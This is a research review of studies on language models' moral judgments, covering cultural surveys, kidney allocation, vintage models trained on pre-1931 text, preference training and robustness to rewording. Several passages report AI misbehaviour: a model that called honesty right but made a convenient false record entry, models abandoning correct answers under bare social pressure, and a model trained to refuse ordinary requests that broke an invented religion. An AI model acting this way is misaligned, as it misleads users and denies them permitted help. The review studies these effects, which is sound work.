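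In a separate survey, readers compared pairs of morals and generally preferred GPT-4o's to those written by people, including people from their own culture. When people had written both morals, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture. Readers can therefore recognise something familiar in a local moral and still choose a polished, general one, so preferring a model's morals is poor evidence that the model represents their culture.

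### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to choose between two patients who need the same kidney, and compared their choices with those people made in earlier studies. Models and people nearly always agreed when one patient had the advantage on every count, but they often disagreed when each patient had the advantage on some counts.

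In one set of comparisons, patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People tended to give age the most weight, but they might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. These models' choices favored the same traits as people's choices did, but one trait overrode the others.

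Across another 14 comparisons, people chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models. One person asked repeatedly might be just as consistent, so the models' consistency is not in itself a flaw in their judgment. But if all hospitals used one system, the patient preferred by the minority would almost never get the kidney.

The researchers also let people and models toss a coin instead of choosing. People took this option in most comparisons, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), a Penn State University article, Hosseini suggests that people may toss the coin because they don't want to accept agency. Some of the difference may reflect people's reluctance to be responsible for a death, as well as doubt about the answer.

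Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions, which improved their predictions of people's choices by up to about 20 percentage points. The models also began to choose a coin flip, but in more than 60 per cent of these cases the person had chosen a patient. The data came mostly from WEIRD populations, so people elsewhere might have different priorities or be less willing to leave the decision to chance.

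### Reporting a friend or relative

Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on a similar problem, in which someone witnesses an assault, burglary or fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

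The models nearly always answered that reporting the offender is right. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was someone close, and explained this by loyalty, including loyalty to family. The models' own decisions were closer to what they called right than to what they predicted people would do.

People also say one thing is right and expect others to do another, so this gap does not make the models unusual. The study had no large human sample to compare it with.

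### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models give for their verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 short cases selected from an existing ethics test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases.

In one case, someone says that a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The difference could matter for an excuse such as "No because my car is red." Someone who rejects irrelevant excuses would also reject this one, but someone who objects only to theft would have no reason to.

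The pattern was similar across the cases about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. When people named the moral principles at stake, they mentioned promise-keeping most often. The models mentioned it much less and appealed more to harm, respect and justice.

People also disagree with each other about reasons, so the gap between people and models should be compared with the gap between people. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both named by the number that at least one of them named. In cases of everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.35 between a person and a model, only somewhat lower than the 0.42 between two people. The reasons a model writes may not be what produced its verdict.

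### Agreement between models

In the same cases, the three leading models agreed with one another more than the people did. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for pairs of people. The difference was larger for the reasons they gave, where the overlap between models was 0.69. All five people came from broadly similar Central European backgrounds, and a more varied group would probably have agreed less.

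*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose the one they preferred. They then estimated how strongly each model favoured each outcome. In their statistical model, the value of outcome *x* varies around an average μ<sub>*x*</sub> with variance σ<sub>*x*</sub>², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

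*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)]

The function Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability, which is 50 per cent if the averages are equal and 84 per cent if the number is 1.

Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's list of estimated values with those of the other models. The lists were more similar for models that did better on a general knowledge test, even when the models came from different families. The researchers suggest that overlapping pretraining data is a major cause, though similar post-training could have the same effect.

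Noise could also explain part of the trend. Less capable models gave less consistent answers, which would make their estimated values look different even if their underlying preferences were the same. The study also did not measure whether people's values were less similar to one another than the models' were. Some differences between models remain. In the kidney study, for example, DeepSeek put age first and Llama put drinking first.

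Khan and colleagues' objection to forced choices applies here too. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed it by presenting each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. But if models respond to forced choices in similar ways, part of their apparent agreement could still come from the format.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that each model has a single ranking of options. If a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, Mazeika's method treats the inconsistency as random noise. The newer paper controlled for the order and labels of the options and still found patterns in these inconsistencies that noise around one ranking can't explain. Two models could therefore have similar average rankings but choose differently in particular situations.

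Estimated preferences may also predict behaviour poorly. In Mazeika's study, the largest models named their highest-valued option in just over 60 per cent of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' estimated preferences and their behaviour.

### Values in real conversations

Experiments that force a model to choose can produce verdicts that users would rarely see. Jin and colleagues found that newer models often refused to decide whom a car should spare, especially when the choice depended on something sensitive such as gender.

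Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed the values that Claude models expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, and sorted 3,307 of those values into a hierarchy. Many, such as transparency, concerned good work or good information and were not moral verdicts. Others depended on the subject, and Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. It usually supported users' prosocial values and resisted others, such as moral nihilism.

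Because the values an assistant expresses vary with the request, a count of them partly reflects what users ask about. An assistant that mostly helps with programming will express values about clear and careful work more often than one that mostly gives family advice. The value labels are also too general to predict moral verdicts. Two assistants could both encourage "healthy boundaries", while one tells an unhappily married user in Lagos that divorce is acceptable and the other advises against it.

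## What models absorb when the training text or moral code is unfamiliar

The models in the survey and dilemma studies learned mainly from modern web text, and companies then trained most of them to be acceptable assistants. Their answers alone can't show whether language models favour particular norms regardless of what they learn from, or adopt the norms of any text they are given. Researchers test this by replacing the pretraining text, altering the post-training, or introducing an unfamiliar norm in the prompt without changing the model.

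A model can describe a norm, role-play it or endorse it. For example, one Brahmin rule forbids a son from cutting his hair in the days after his father's death. A model describes the rule if it correctly reports who holds it and what it forbids. It role-plays the rule if it condemns the haircut after a user asks it to answer as a Brahmin who keeps the custom. It endorses the rule if it condemns the haircut when nobody has asked for that outlook. Endorsement here means only a pattern in the model's default verdicts.

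### Talkie and its modern twin

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. Its makers chose that cutoff because American copyright no longer covers works from before 1931.

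They also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on recent web pages. If the two models gave different moral verdicts, the training text would be the most likely cause, because little else differs between them.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, made a similar comparison using historical writing, not moral verdicts. They took 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, and checked whether a model gave the genuine period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. When the answer was a passage suited to a particular kind of writer, Talkie's base model ranked the genuine answer highest 25 per cent of the time, and its twin did so 14 per cent of the time. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44 and 34 per cent. Some of the gap comes from style,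 because a model trained on web pages gives modern phrasing a higher probability even when the content is wrong.

Levine and colleagues found that Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because their filter failed to remove some later documents. Its training text also contains many errors made by the software that converted scanned pages to text. In their tests, models trained on such raw text gained only 30 per cent as much as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

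Post-training added more modern influence. Talkie's makers first trained it to converse using questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its replies, and trained it on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version answered in web-style lists after this process. The makers acknowledge that such feedback inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period, so some of the chat version's moral answers may reflect the kind of reply a 2026 model rates highly.

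### Twelve moral questions for Talkie and GPT-5.5

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared moral verdicts from Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. The researchers started with about 420 survey wordings, including many that Gallup first used between 1935 and 1969, and 44 more from the General Social Survey, which has polled Americans since 1972. They dropped questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood, along with predictions and questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. Forty-one questions remained, and the researchers chose 12 of them.

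The researchers then rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence without any moral words, so that the model had to supply the verdict. For example, a 1936 poll asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version described a married woman taking a paying job in those circumstances and stopped after "is". The model completed the sentence with a one-word judgment and then gave a reason. They sampled at least 25 answers per question from each model and prioritized the side it took most often.

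Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to ten of the 12 questions. The 12 questions covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and whether a school should employ an openly gay teacher.

Ten out of 12 probably overstates how often the two models disagree about morality in general, because the researchers wanted contested topics. They ranked the General Social Survey candidates by how much public opinion had changed over the decades, which favours questions on which old and new text are likely to conflict. Questions about lying to a friend or robbing a neighbour would probably have produced far more agreement, since ethnographers have found that most societies they have studied approve of loyalty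 and respect for property.

The method also made the models look more decided than they were. In 94 of 300 initial attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position, so the researchers made it choose between two sides. Answers on euthanasia and physical punishment were split, but the recorded verdict doesn't show this.

Some of the disagreement may be about facts rather than values. In Talkie's answers, striking a misbehaving child was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage. Both reasons are claims about consequences, and "unsuccessful" is as much a prediction as a condemnation. These disagreements might therefore come from false beliefs common in the old text. But as with Julie and Mark, the condemnation may have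 come first and the expectation of harm second. A better test would be to give Talkie modern evidence about mixed marriages and see whether its answer changed.

Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls and found that they matched the majority view on five of the eight Gallup questions. None of these polls predates Talkie's cutoff, and some are decades later, so a mismatch could mean that Talkie is wrong about its own time or that opinion had changed by the time of the poll.

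The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training text either, because the two models also differ in size, capability and post-training. The paper describes Talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another. If the researchers used the tuned version, Claude had some influence on the supposedly historical model. They suggest Talkie's modern twin as a closer comparison.

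They mainly wanted to know how people today respond to such a model. They randomly assigned 240 British and American adults to talk with Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts. On a 1-to-7 scale, the Talkie group lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. There was little sign that talking with Talkie made people reconsider their own values. Several participants challenged Talkie because it endorsed equality in general and then judged particular groups unfavourably.

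### Whose past the old text records

A vintage model learns from what people wrote, published and preserved. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing disproportionately reflects the experience of elites. If Talkie's answers are disapproving of married women taking jobs, they may reflect what journalists and clergymen wrote, while the women who worked in mills and kitchens published much less. Talkie's training text also includes many nineteenth-century works, and training on a long period doesn't ensure that a model can tell one decade's views from another's.

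Models trained on old text do repeat its prejudices, and not only in English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents small models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Both tested models continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" as a newspaper column. One used the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other wrote a demographic analysis with invented and contradictory numbers. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

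The antisemitic column shows that the model can reproduce the period's prejudice when the prompt names the topic. It is weaker evidence of endorsement, because a base model continues the text it is given, and a column with that headline would often have been hostile. To test for endorsement, researchers would need to see how the model judges a dispute between a Jewish and a Christian trader when the prompt contains no such cue.

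Another way to study past norms is to ask a modern model to role-play them. When Underwood and colleagues had models write freely in the manner of a given period and social setting, GPT-5.6 scored 72 and the chat version of Talkie scored 33, on a scale where genuine period passages scored about 90. But the modern models exaggerated whatever differs most from present norms. Their female characters could be excessively pious, and their dialogue had too many thees and thous. In the survey studies, models made living societies look too similar. A user who asks a modern model what Victorians thought about women may get the opposite error, because the model may make the past look more different from the present than it was.

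### Fiction from seven decades

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so other researchers have further trained existing models on old text. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 popular novels, mainly bestsellers, published from the 1950s to the 2010s. They trained three models separately on each decade's novels, making seven versions of each model. Each version then completed a set of unfinished sentences, including one about the chief executive of a company where the speaker has an interview. The researchers collected 50 completions per sentence and used GPT-4 to classify the people in them.

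The reported share of completions with a woman as chief executive rose from 8 per cent for the 1950s to 22 per cent for the 2010s. No completions for the 1980s mentioned a same-sex relationship, compared with 10 per cent for the 2000s. In a sentence about who had defaced a monument, the culprit was Muslim in 26 per cent of completions for the 1990s and 38 per cent for the 2000s. The researchers link this increase to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

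But with only 50 completions, the rise from 26 to 38 per cent is a difference of six answers. The version trained on novels from the 1980s had already reached 36 per cent, so a figure that high can arise without the attacks. The long-run rise in female executives is easier to believe, though it was only from four answers to 11.

These results show that a modest amount of fiction can change what a model treats as typical, even after pretraining on modern text, but they don't show a change in its moral verdicts. A novelist in the 1950s could write about male executives while thinking that women should have the same chances, and a model trained on the novel would learn to expect male executives without learning what the novelist thought. Most of the novelists were white, and most were men, so the books are also a narrow record of what people in each decade thought.

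### Training a model to affirm a religion

An experiment with two religions, one of them invented, tested whether a model that learns to affirm a moral outlook will also act on it. The researcher trained a 12-billion-parameter base model from Mistral on questions and answers written from a Catholic's point of view. Some answers reported what the Church teaches and others stated Catholic beliefs as true, but none contained a refusal. The researcher then asked the model for help with about 40 things that Catholic teaching forbids, and it refused about 80 per cent of the time.

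It refused only about 8 per cent of 40 requests that the researcher meant to be unrelated to Catholicism, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. One of those refusals was reasonable, because the request concerned communism, which the Church has condemned.

The model may have known from pretraining how Catholics respond to such requests. To rule this out, the researcher invented a religion, Gramenism, that could not have appeared in the pretraining text. Gramenists worship God as the Eternal Blade present in all grasses and regard monoculture as the source of evil. They don't eat bread made from a single grain, and they avoid making a habit of eating alone. After training on Gramenist answers, the model refused about 60 per cent of requests that broke the religion's rules. Some of its failures came from misunderstanding the religion. For example, it gave one user a recipe for single-grain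 bread and wrote as if Gramenists loved it.

The training mix also included ordinary factual answers. Two of the three versions contained refusals unrelated to morality, in which the model declined because a question was unclear or too broad, or because it lacked current information.

| | Catholic, with non-moral refusals | Catholic, without them | Gramenist, with non-moral refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
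| Training examples | 6,000 | 6,000 | About 12,000 |
| Ordinary answers | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Religious answers | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Non-moral refusals | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Requests against the religion that the model refused | About 80% | About 17% | About 60% |

Without the non-moral refusals, the Catholic model refused only about 17 per cent of forbidden requests and gave evasive or partial answers to a similar share. Every example in its training answered the question, so it learned that an assistant always answers. From the non-moral refusals, it learned that an assistant can decline, and it applied this to requests that conflicted with the religion. One explanation is that the model learned to imitate a particular kind of character. People who call an act gravely wrong usually do not help with it, but the examples without refusals depicted someone who answers every question, however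 muddled, and such a person is unlikely to object on principle.

The percentages are rough because another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The researcher doesn't consider such judges very reliable and checked the judgments only by reading examples. The researcher also wrote the test requests. The reported results don't include a model trained only on ordinary answers and non-moral refusals. Such a model might have refused some of the requests that Catholics object to. This omission matters less for Gramenism, since ordinary assistants don't refuse to help with bread.

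The Gramenist result is the clearest evidence that a model can adopt a moral code no society has held. The model follows the code even when the user doesn't ask it to act as a Gramenist, so this is more than role-play. But the invented taboos were harmless and the model hadn't been trained to oppose them, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished assistant would adopt a cruel code as easily or give up norms it already endorses.

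Models don't always act on the judgments they give. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) presents the same situation in two ways. In one version, the model judges what a third person should do. In the other, the model is told that it is that person and must choose what to do when breaking a moral norm would be convenient. In one case about recording a figure, OLMo 3 7B Instruct consistently favoured the honest entry as a judge, but as the person involved it made the convenient entry of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. A test of whether a model has absorbed a norm should therefore measure its choices as well as its judgments.

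### How post-training changes a base model's outlook

If post-training can add a religion to a model, ordinary post-training might be responsible for most of what assistants say about right and wrong. Comparisons with base models suggest that models learn moral distinctions in pretraining and that post-training changes how much weight those distinctions get.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their post-trained versions. They gave each model short scenarios about the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and recorded its internal activity as lists of numbers. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activity on other scenarios from the average on scenarios about that foundation, which gave them a direction in the model's internal space. They then tested whether Reddit posts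 that people had labelled as about care, for example, lay further along the care direction than posts about ordinary social conventions.

The directions did so for all five foundations in all seven base models, though the weakest separations may have been only slightly better than chance. Pushing a model's activity further along one of these directions also usually raised its score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire.

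Post-training then changed these distinctions differently across models. It made care easier to separate in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and purity easier to separate in Mistral's model, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in the smallest Qwen model. A model needs to distinguish care from purity to describe either, but this does not determine which one it gives more weight in its verdicts.

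Companies' post-training choices can also push models' moral outlooks in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) studied how models weigh a culture's norms against an individual's preferences, as when a guest would rather not follow a local custom. Post-training made Llama noticeably more willing, and Qwen slightly more willing, to allow the personal preference, but it made DeepSeek's and Mistral's models more inclined to follow the cultural norm.

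Developers may not intend these changes. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on value-laden topics throughout post-training. Most of the change came very early, when the models learned from example replies. The same base model ended up with different values depending on which of two common datasets supplied the examples, even though both are meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Later training on a standard set of preferences between answers changed their stances very little.

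### How one-sided training affects steerability

That last result depends on the preferences used. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that preference training can greatly change a model's default verdicts when all the preferences favour the same side. They also tested such a model's steerability, meaning whether it can still take the other side when a user wants it to.

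Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six such differences. They kept all the questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

The mathematics of reward-based post-training shows why a small bias can grow. Training raises the probability of answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. If answers on one side earn Δ more reward than answers on the other, and β measures how strongly training pursues reward, then in the ideal case

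odds after training = odds before training × *e*<sup>βΔ</sup>

Suppose a base model is equally likely to accept or condemn divorce, and that a slight majority of raters gives acceptance an advantage of 0.1. The trained model accepts divorce 73 per cent of the time with β at 10 and more than 99 per cent of the time with β at 50, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

In the experiments, the side favoured in training soon dominated the models' default answers, including those about work and family. Dierking and colleagues then tested steering and recognition. For steering, they described one side as a principle and told the model to decide by it. For recognition, they asked the model which of the two options expressed that side. Default answers, steering and recognition correspond roughly to endorsing, role-playing and describing a norm. A model passed a steering or recognition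 question only if it got both sides right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1.

| Measure | After one-sided training | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Default answers (endorsing) | Nearly always the trained side | Mostly unchanged |
| Steering (role-playing) | Near zero | Over 90% |
| Recognition (describing) | Near zero | Over 90% |

Before training, the models could follow either side when told to. As training went on, they lost the ability to follow the opposed side, and recognition fell at a similar rate. Most of the failures were "can't" failures, in which the model fails to identify the right answer, rather than "won't" failures, in which it identifies the answer but doesn't give it.

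This doesn't mean the models had forgotten what collectivism is. Random guessing would get both sides right on about a quarter of the questions, so a score near zero suggests that the model picked the trained option whatever the question was. Some versions that no longer chose the opposed option could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. Recognition returned after a few more training steps, which would be surprising if the knowledge were gone. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so training on one may have directly helped with the other.

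Models already in use may not have the same weakness, because every training example in these runs favoured the same side, while companies combine many aims in training. Finished assistants seem to retain the ability to describe a country's views better than the ability to role-play them. The best models in *EvalMORAAL* predicted national opinion well, while those that Khan and colleagues tested were erratic when told to answer from a country's perspective.

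*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tested a related skill, adapting to the information in a prompt. Ordinary post-trained models struggled, and base models were very hard to beat. The paper's own post-training method mostly matched the base models and sometimes improved on them. Ordinary post-training also made the Gemma and Qwen models' probabilities less accurate in all ten comparisons. A model with less accurate probabilities may be too confident in one answer when people are divided.

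Dierking and colleagues propose to protect minority views during training by setting a target for how often each side should appear. In their solution, the share of each side is proportional to

*p*<sup>1−α</sup> × *q*<sup>α</sup>

where *p* is the share it would get from reward alone, *q* is the target share and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the target. If reward alone would give a split of 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, an α of one half gives about 91 to 9. The minority view is still rare but no longer almost absent. In a first trial with two settings, a practical version of the method moved the models' answers closer to the target. Someone still has to choose the target, and for divorce, an even split, the Indian proportions and the Swedish proportions would give three different models.

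### Working out a rule from a group's sanctions

In the steering tests, the prompt stated the norm, but a newcomer to a real community usually has to infer the norms from what people do and how they react. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call this ability *normative competence* and tested it with groups of language models in *Reading the Room*.

A newcomer model joined two others to answer hard academic questions. The two established models followed a hidden rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The researchers wrote 48 such rules and made them arbitrary so that a model couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

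The newcomer rarely followed the rule when given only a record of the last ten discussions, even with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. It did considerably better with an added component that analyzed the other members' messages and edited the newcomer's reply before sending it. One version of this component imitated the examples, another first wrote down the rule it inferred, and a third compared accepted messages with rejected ones. Success still varied widely with the type of rule and the model that did the editing.

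The researchers then gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one group, the rule was to include a certain symbol, but individual members also used a triangle or the words "side" and "velmish". The component inferred that every reply had to contain all four. Versions that took rejections into account copied fewer habits but still copied some.

The models kept copying when it hurt their performance. The researchers limited replies to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editor, then lost more than half of both its accuracy and its success with the rule. Young children also copy pointless actions, perhaps because they take the actions for rules, but they copy less when it puts them at a disadvantage.

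Ethnographers distinguish norms from habits by how people react when someone departs from them. The rejected messages contained this evidence, but the models made poor use of it. In an online community of Navajo speakers, for example, a model with the same weakness might copy one member's way of greeting people as faithfully as a rule about how to speak of the dead.

Moral norms could be easier for models to learn than these invented rules. People who object to a moral wrong usually say what they object to, which is more informative than silence, and pretraining text covers most common wrongs. Pretraining would help less in a community whose rules are poorly recorded in text, and it could mislead a model where a familiar act has an unfamiliar meaning. Even a newcomer that learned every rule in the experiment would have shown only conformity, because it had to follow the rule to see the others'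 answers.

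## Whether models' moral judgments hold up under reasoning and challenge

A model has a moral disposition only if its answers are fairly stable. Its verdict on a quarrel shouldn't depend on the weather that day, but it could reasonably change in response to a good argument, as a thoughtful person's sometimes does. Researchers have therefore tested models both by changing irrelevant details and by giving them reasons or time to think.

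### Instant and thinking modes

Many recent models can answer either instantly or in a thinking mode, in which they write out some reasoning first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models in both modes on 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and current disputes such as autonomous weapons. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

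| Model | Average reasoning per answer (tokens) | Verdicts that changed | Named ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Few verdicts changed, and some of those changes were probably due to chance, since a model's three attempts in the same mode gave different verdicts on up to seven scenarios. The models more often changed the ethical theory they cited, such as utilitarianism. Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning are only a sentence or two, so its stability is poor evidence of how longer reasoning would affect its verdicts.

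Madur also checked whether thinking made the five models agree more, by counting how many of the ten possible pairs agreed on each scenario. In instant mode, all ten pairs agreed on 79 scenarios, and an average of 5.4 pairs agreed on the other 21. With thinking on, the average for those 21 rose to 6.7. Madur treats this increase as only suggestive because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

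Another reason for caution is that Madur picked out the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed about them in instant mode, so some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared in any second round. The models already agreed on the other 79 scenarios, so those could only lose agreement, and four of them did. Over all 100 scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1.

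The scenarios were all in English, and many were famous cases whose usual answers the models had probably seen in training. Madur collected no human verdicts, so the study can't show whether thinking brought the models' judgments closer to people's.

### The same conflict told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that Li and colleagues also used. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Surface edits changed something irrelevant, such as the weather. Viewpoint edits either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. Persuasive edits added a remark such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

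Four models then made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. For each one, the model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the one on the original post.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
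| Persuasive edits | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint edits | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Original post, three runs not unanimous | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no more effect than chance variation between runs. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the last row counts a post if any of three runs differed, and a single new run would differ from the majority less often. Surface edits may therefore have had a small real effect. The effect of viewpoint was much larger than chance variation, however that variation is counted.

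In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post was edited to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three models blamed him. Simply flattering him would have produced the opposite result. The models seem to have treated his confidence as a bad sign, as some people would.

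Some sensitivity to viewpoint may also be reasonable. A third-person account can make a narrator's intentions less clear, and intentions matter to most people's judgments of blame. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but the edits could still have made subtler changes. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might judge a friend's confession differently from a report about a stranger.

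Verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict rather than after changed 23 per cent of verdicts. In a sample chosen to balance the different verdicts, models blamed the narrator alone 38 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for a verdict first. When they received only the story, with no instructions, they did so 9 per cent of the time and mostly offered support and practical advice. Four reasoning models were also affected, with 19 per cent of their verdicts changing in the same sample.

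The ELEPHANT benchmark tests whether models' leniency towards narrators is flattery by also telling the story from the other person's side. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports that a small Gemma model sided with both narrators in 45 per cent of cases. If only one party was at fault, at least one of those two verdicts must be wrong.

### Pressure without reasons, and reasons

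In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without saying why, so a model that gave way was only conforming. On factual questions, models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and gave up 32 per cent of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step made them give way more often in both directions.

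The moral result is weaker than it looks, because before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing between two options. If a model's answers bear no relation to the benchmark's, then dividing them into right and wrong is close to arbitrary, and pressure should affect both groups about equally. The study is therefore better evidence that models give way on moral questions than that they can't tell good pressure from bad.

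Another researcher gave three models (Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5) ten dilemmas from classic texts. Each model answered each dilemma three times before seeing a counterargument and three times after. In a dilemma from Sophocles, an envoy can end a war by deceiving a veteran whom his own side had abandoned. All three models approved of the deception at first. After an argument about the veteran's dignity, Llama rejected it every time, while the other two still approved of it.

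Only 11 of the 90 answers changed, and the changes did not bring the models closer to agreement. The models disagreed on three dilemmas beforehand and four afterwards, but there were too few dilemmas to establish that arguments drive models apart.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve moral judgment by training the small Gemma model to argue well. It wrote competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, judged which were better, and learned from the winners. The training made the model more decisive but did not make it a better judge. Reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 per cent, and it hedged less and used "must" and "should" more. But it still sided with both narrators about as often as before, and its accuracy at picking the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

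### Deliberation before action

Reasoning can also affect whether a model acts on its own moral judgment. *Principled Under Pressure*, the October 2026 study in which a model said one entry in a record was right and then often made a different one, tested this in two small open models, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1. In one condition, the model reasoned about what was at stake before it chose an action. In the other, it restated the situation within the same length limit, without evaluating anything. This second condition was a control, since any extra writing might change the model's choice.

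Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the norm-breaking action by about 8 percentage points in OLMo and 35 points in Llama, compared with the restatement. The two figures aren't comparable because OLMo usually ran out of space before it finished reasoning. In OLMo, a single sentence naming the norm had about a third of the effect of reasoning, so part of the benefit of reasoning may come from mentioning the norm.

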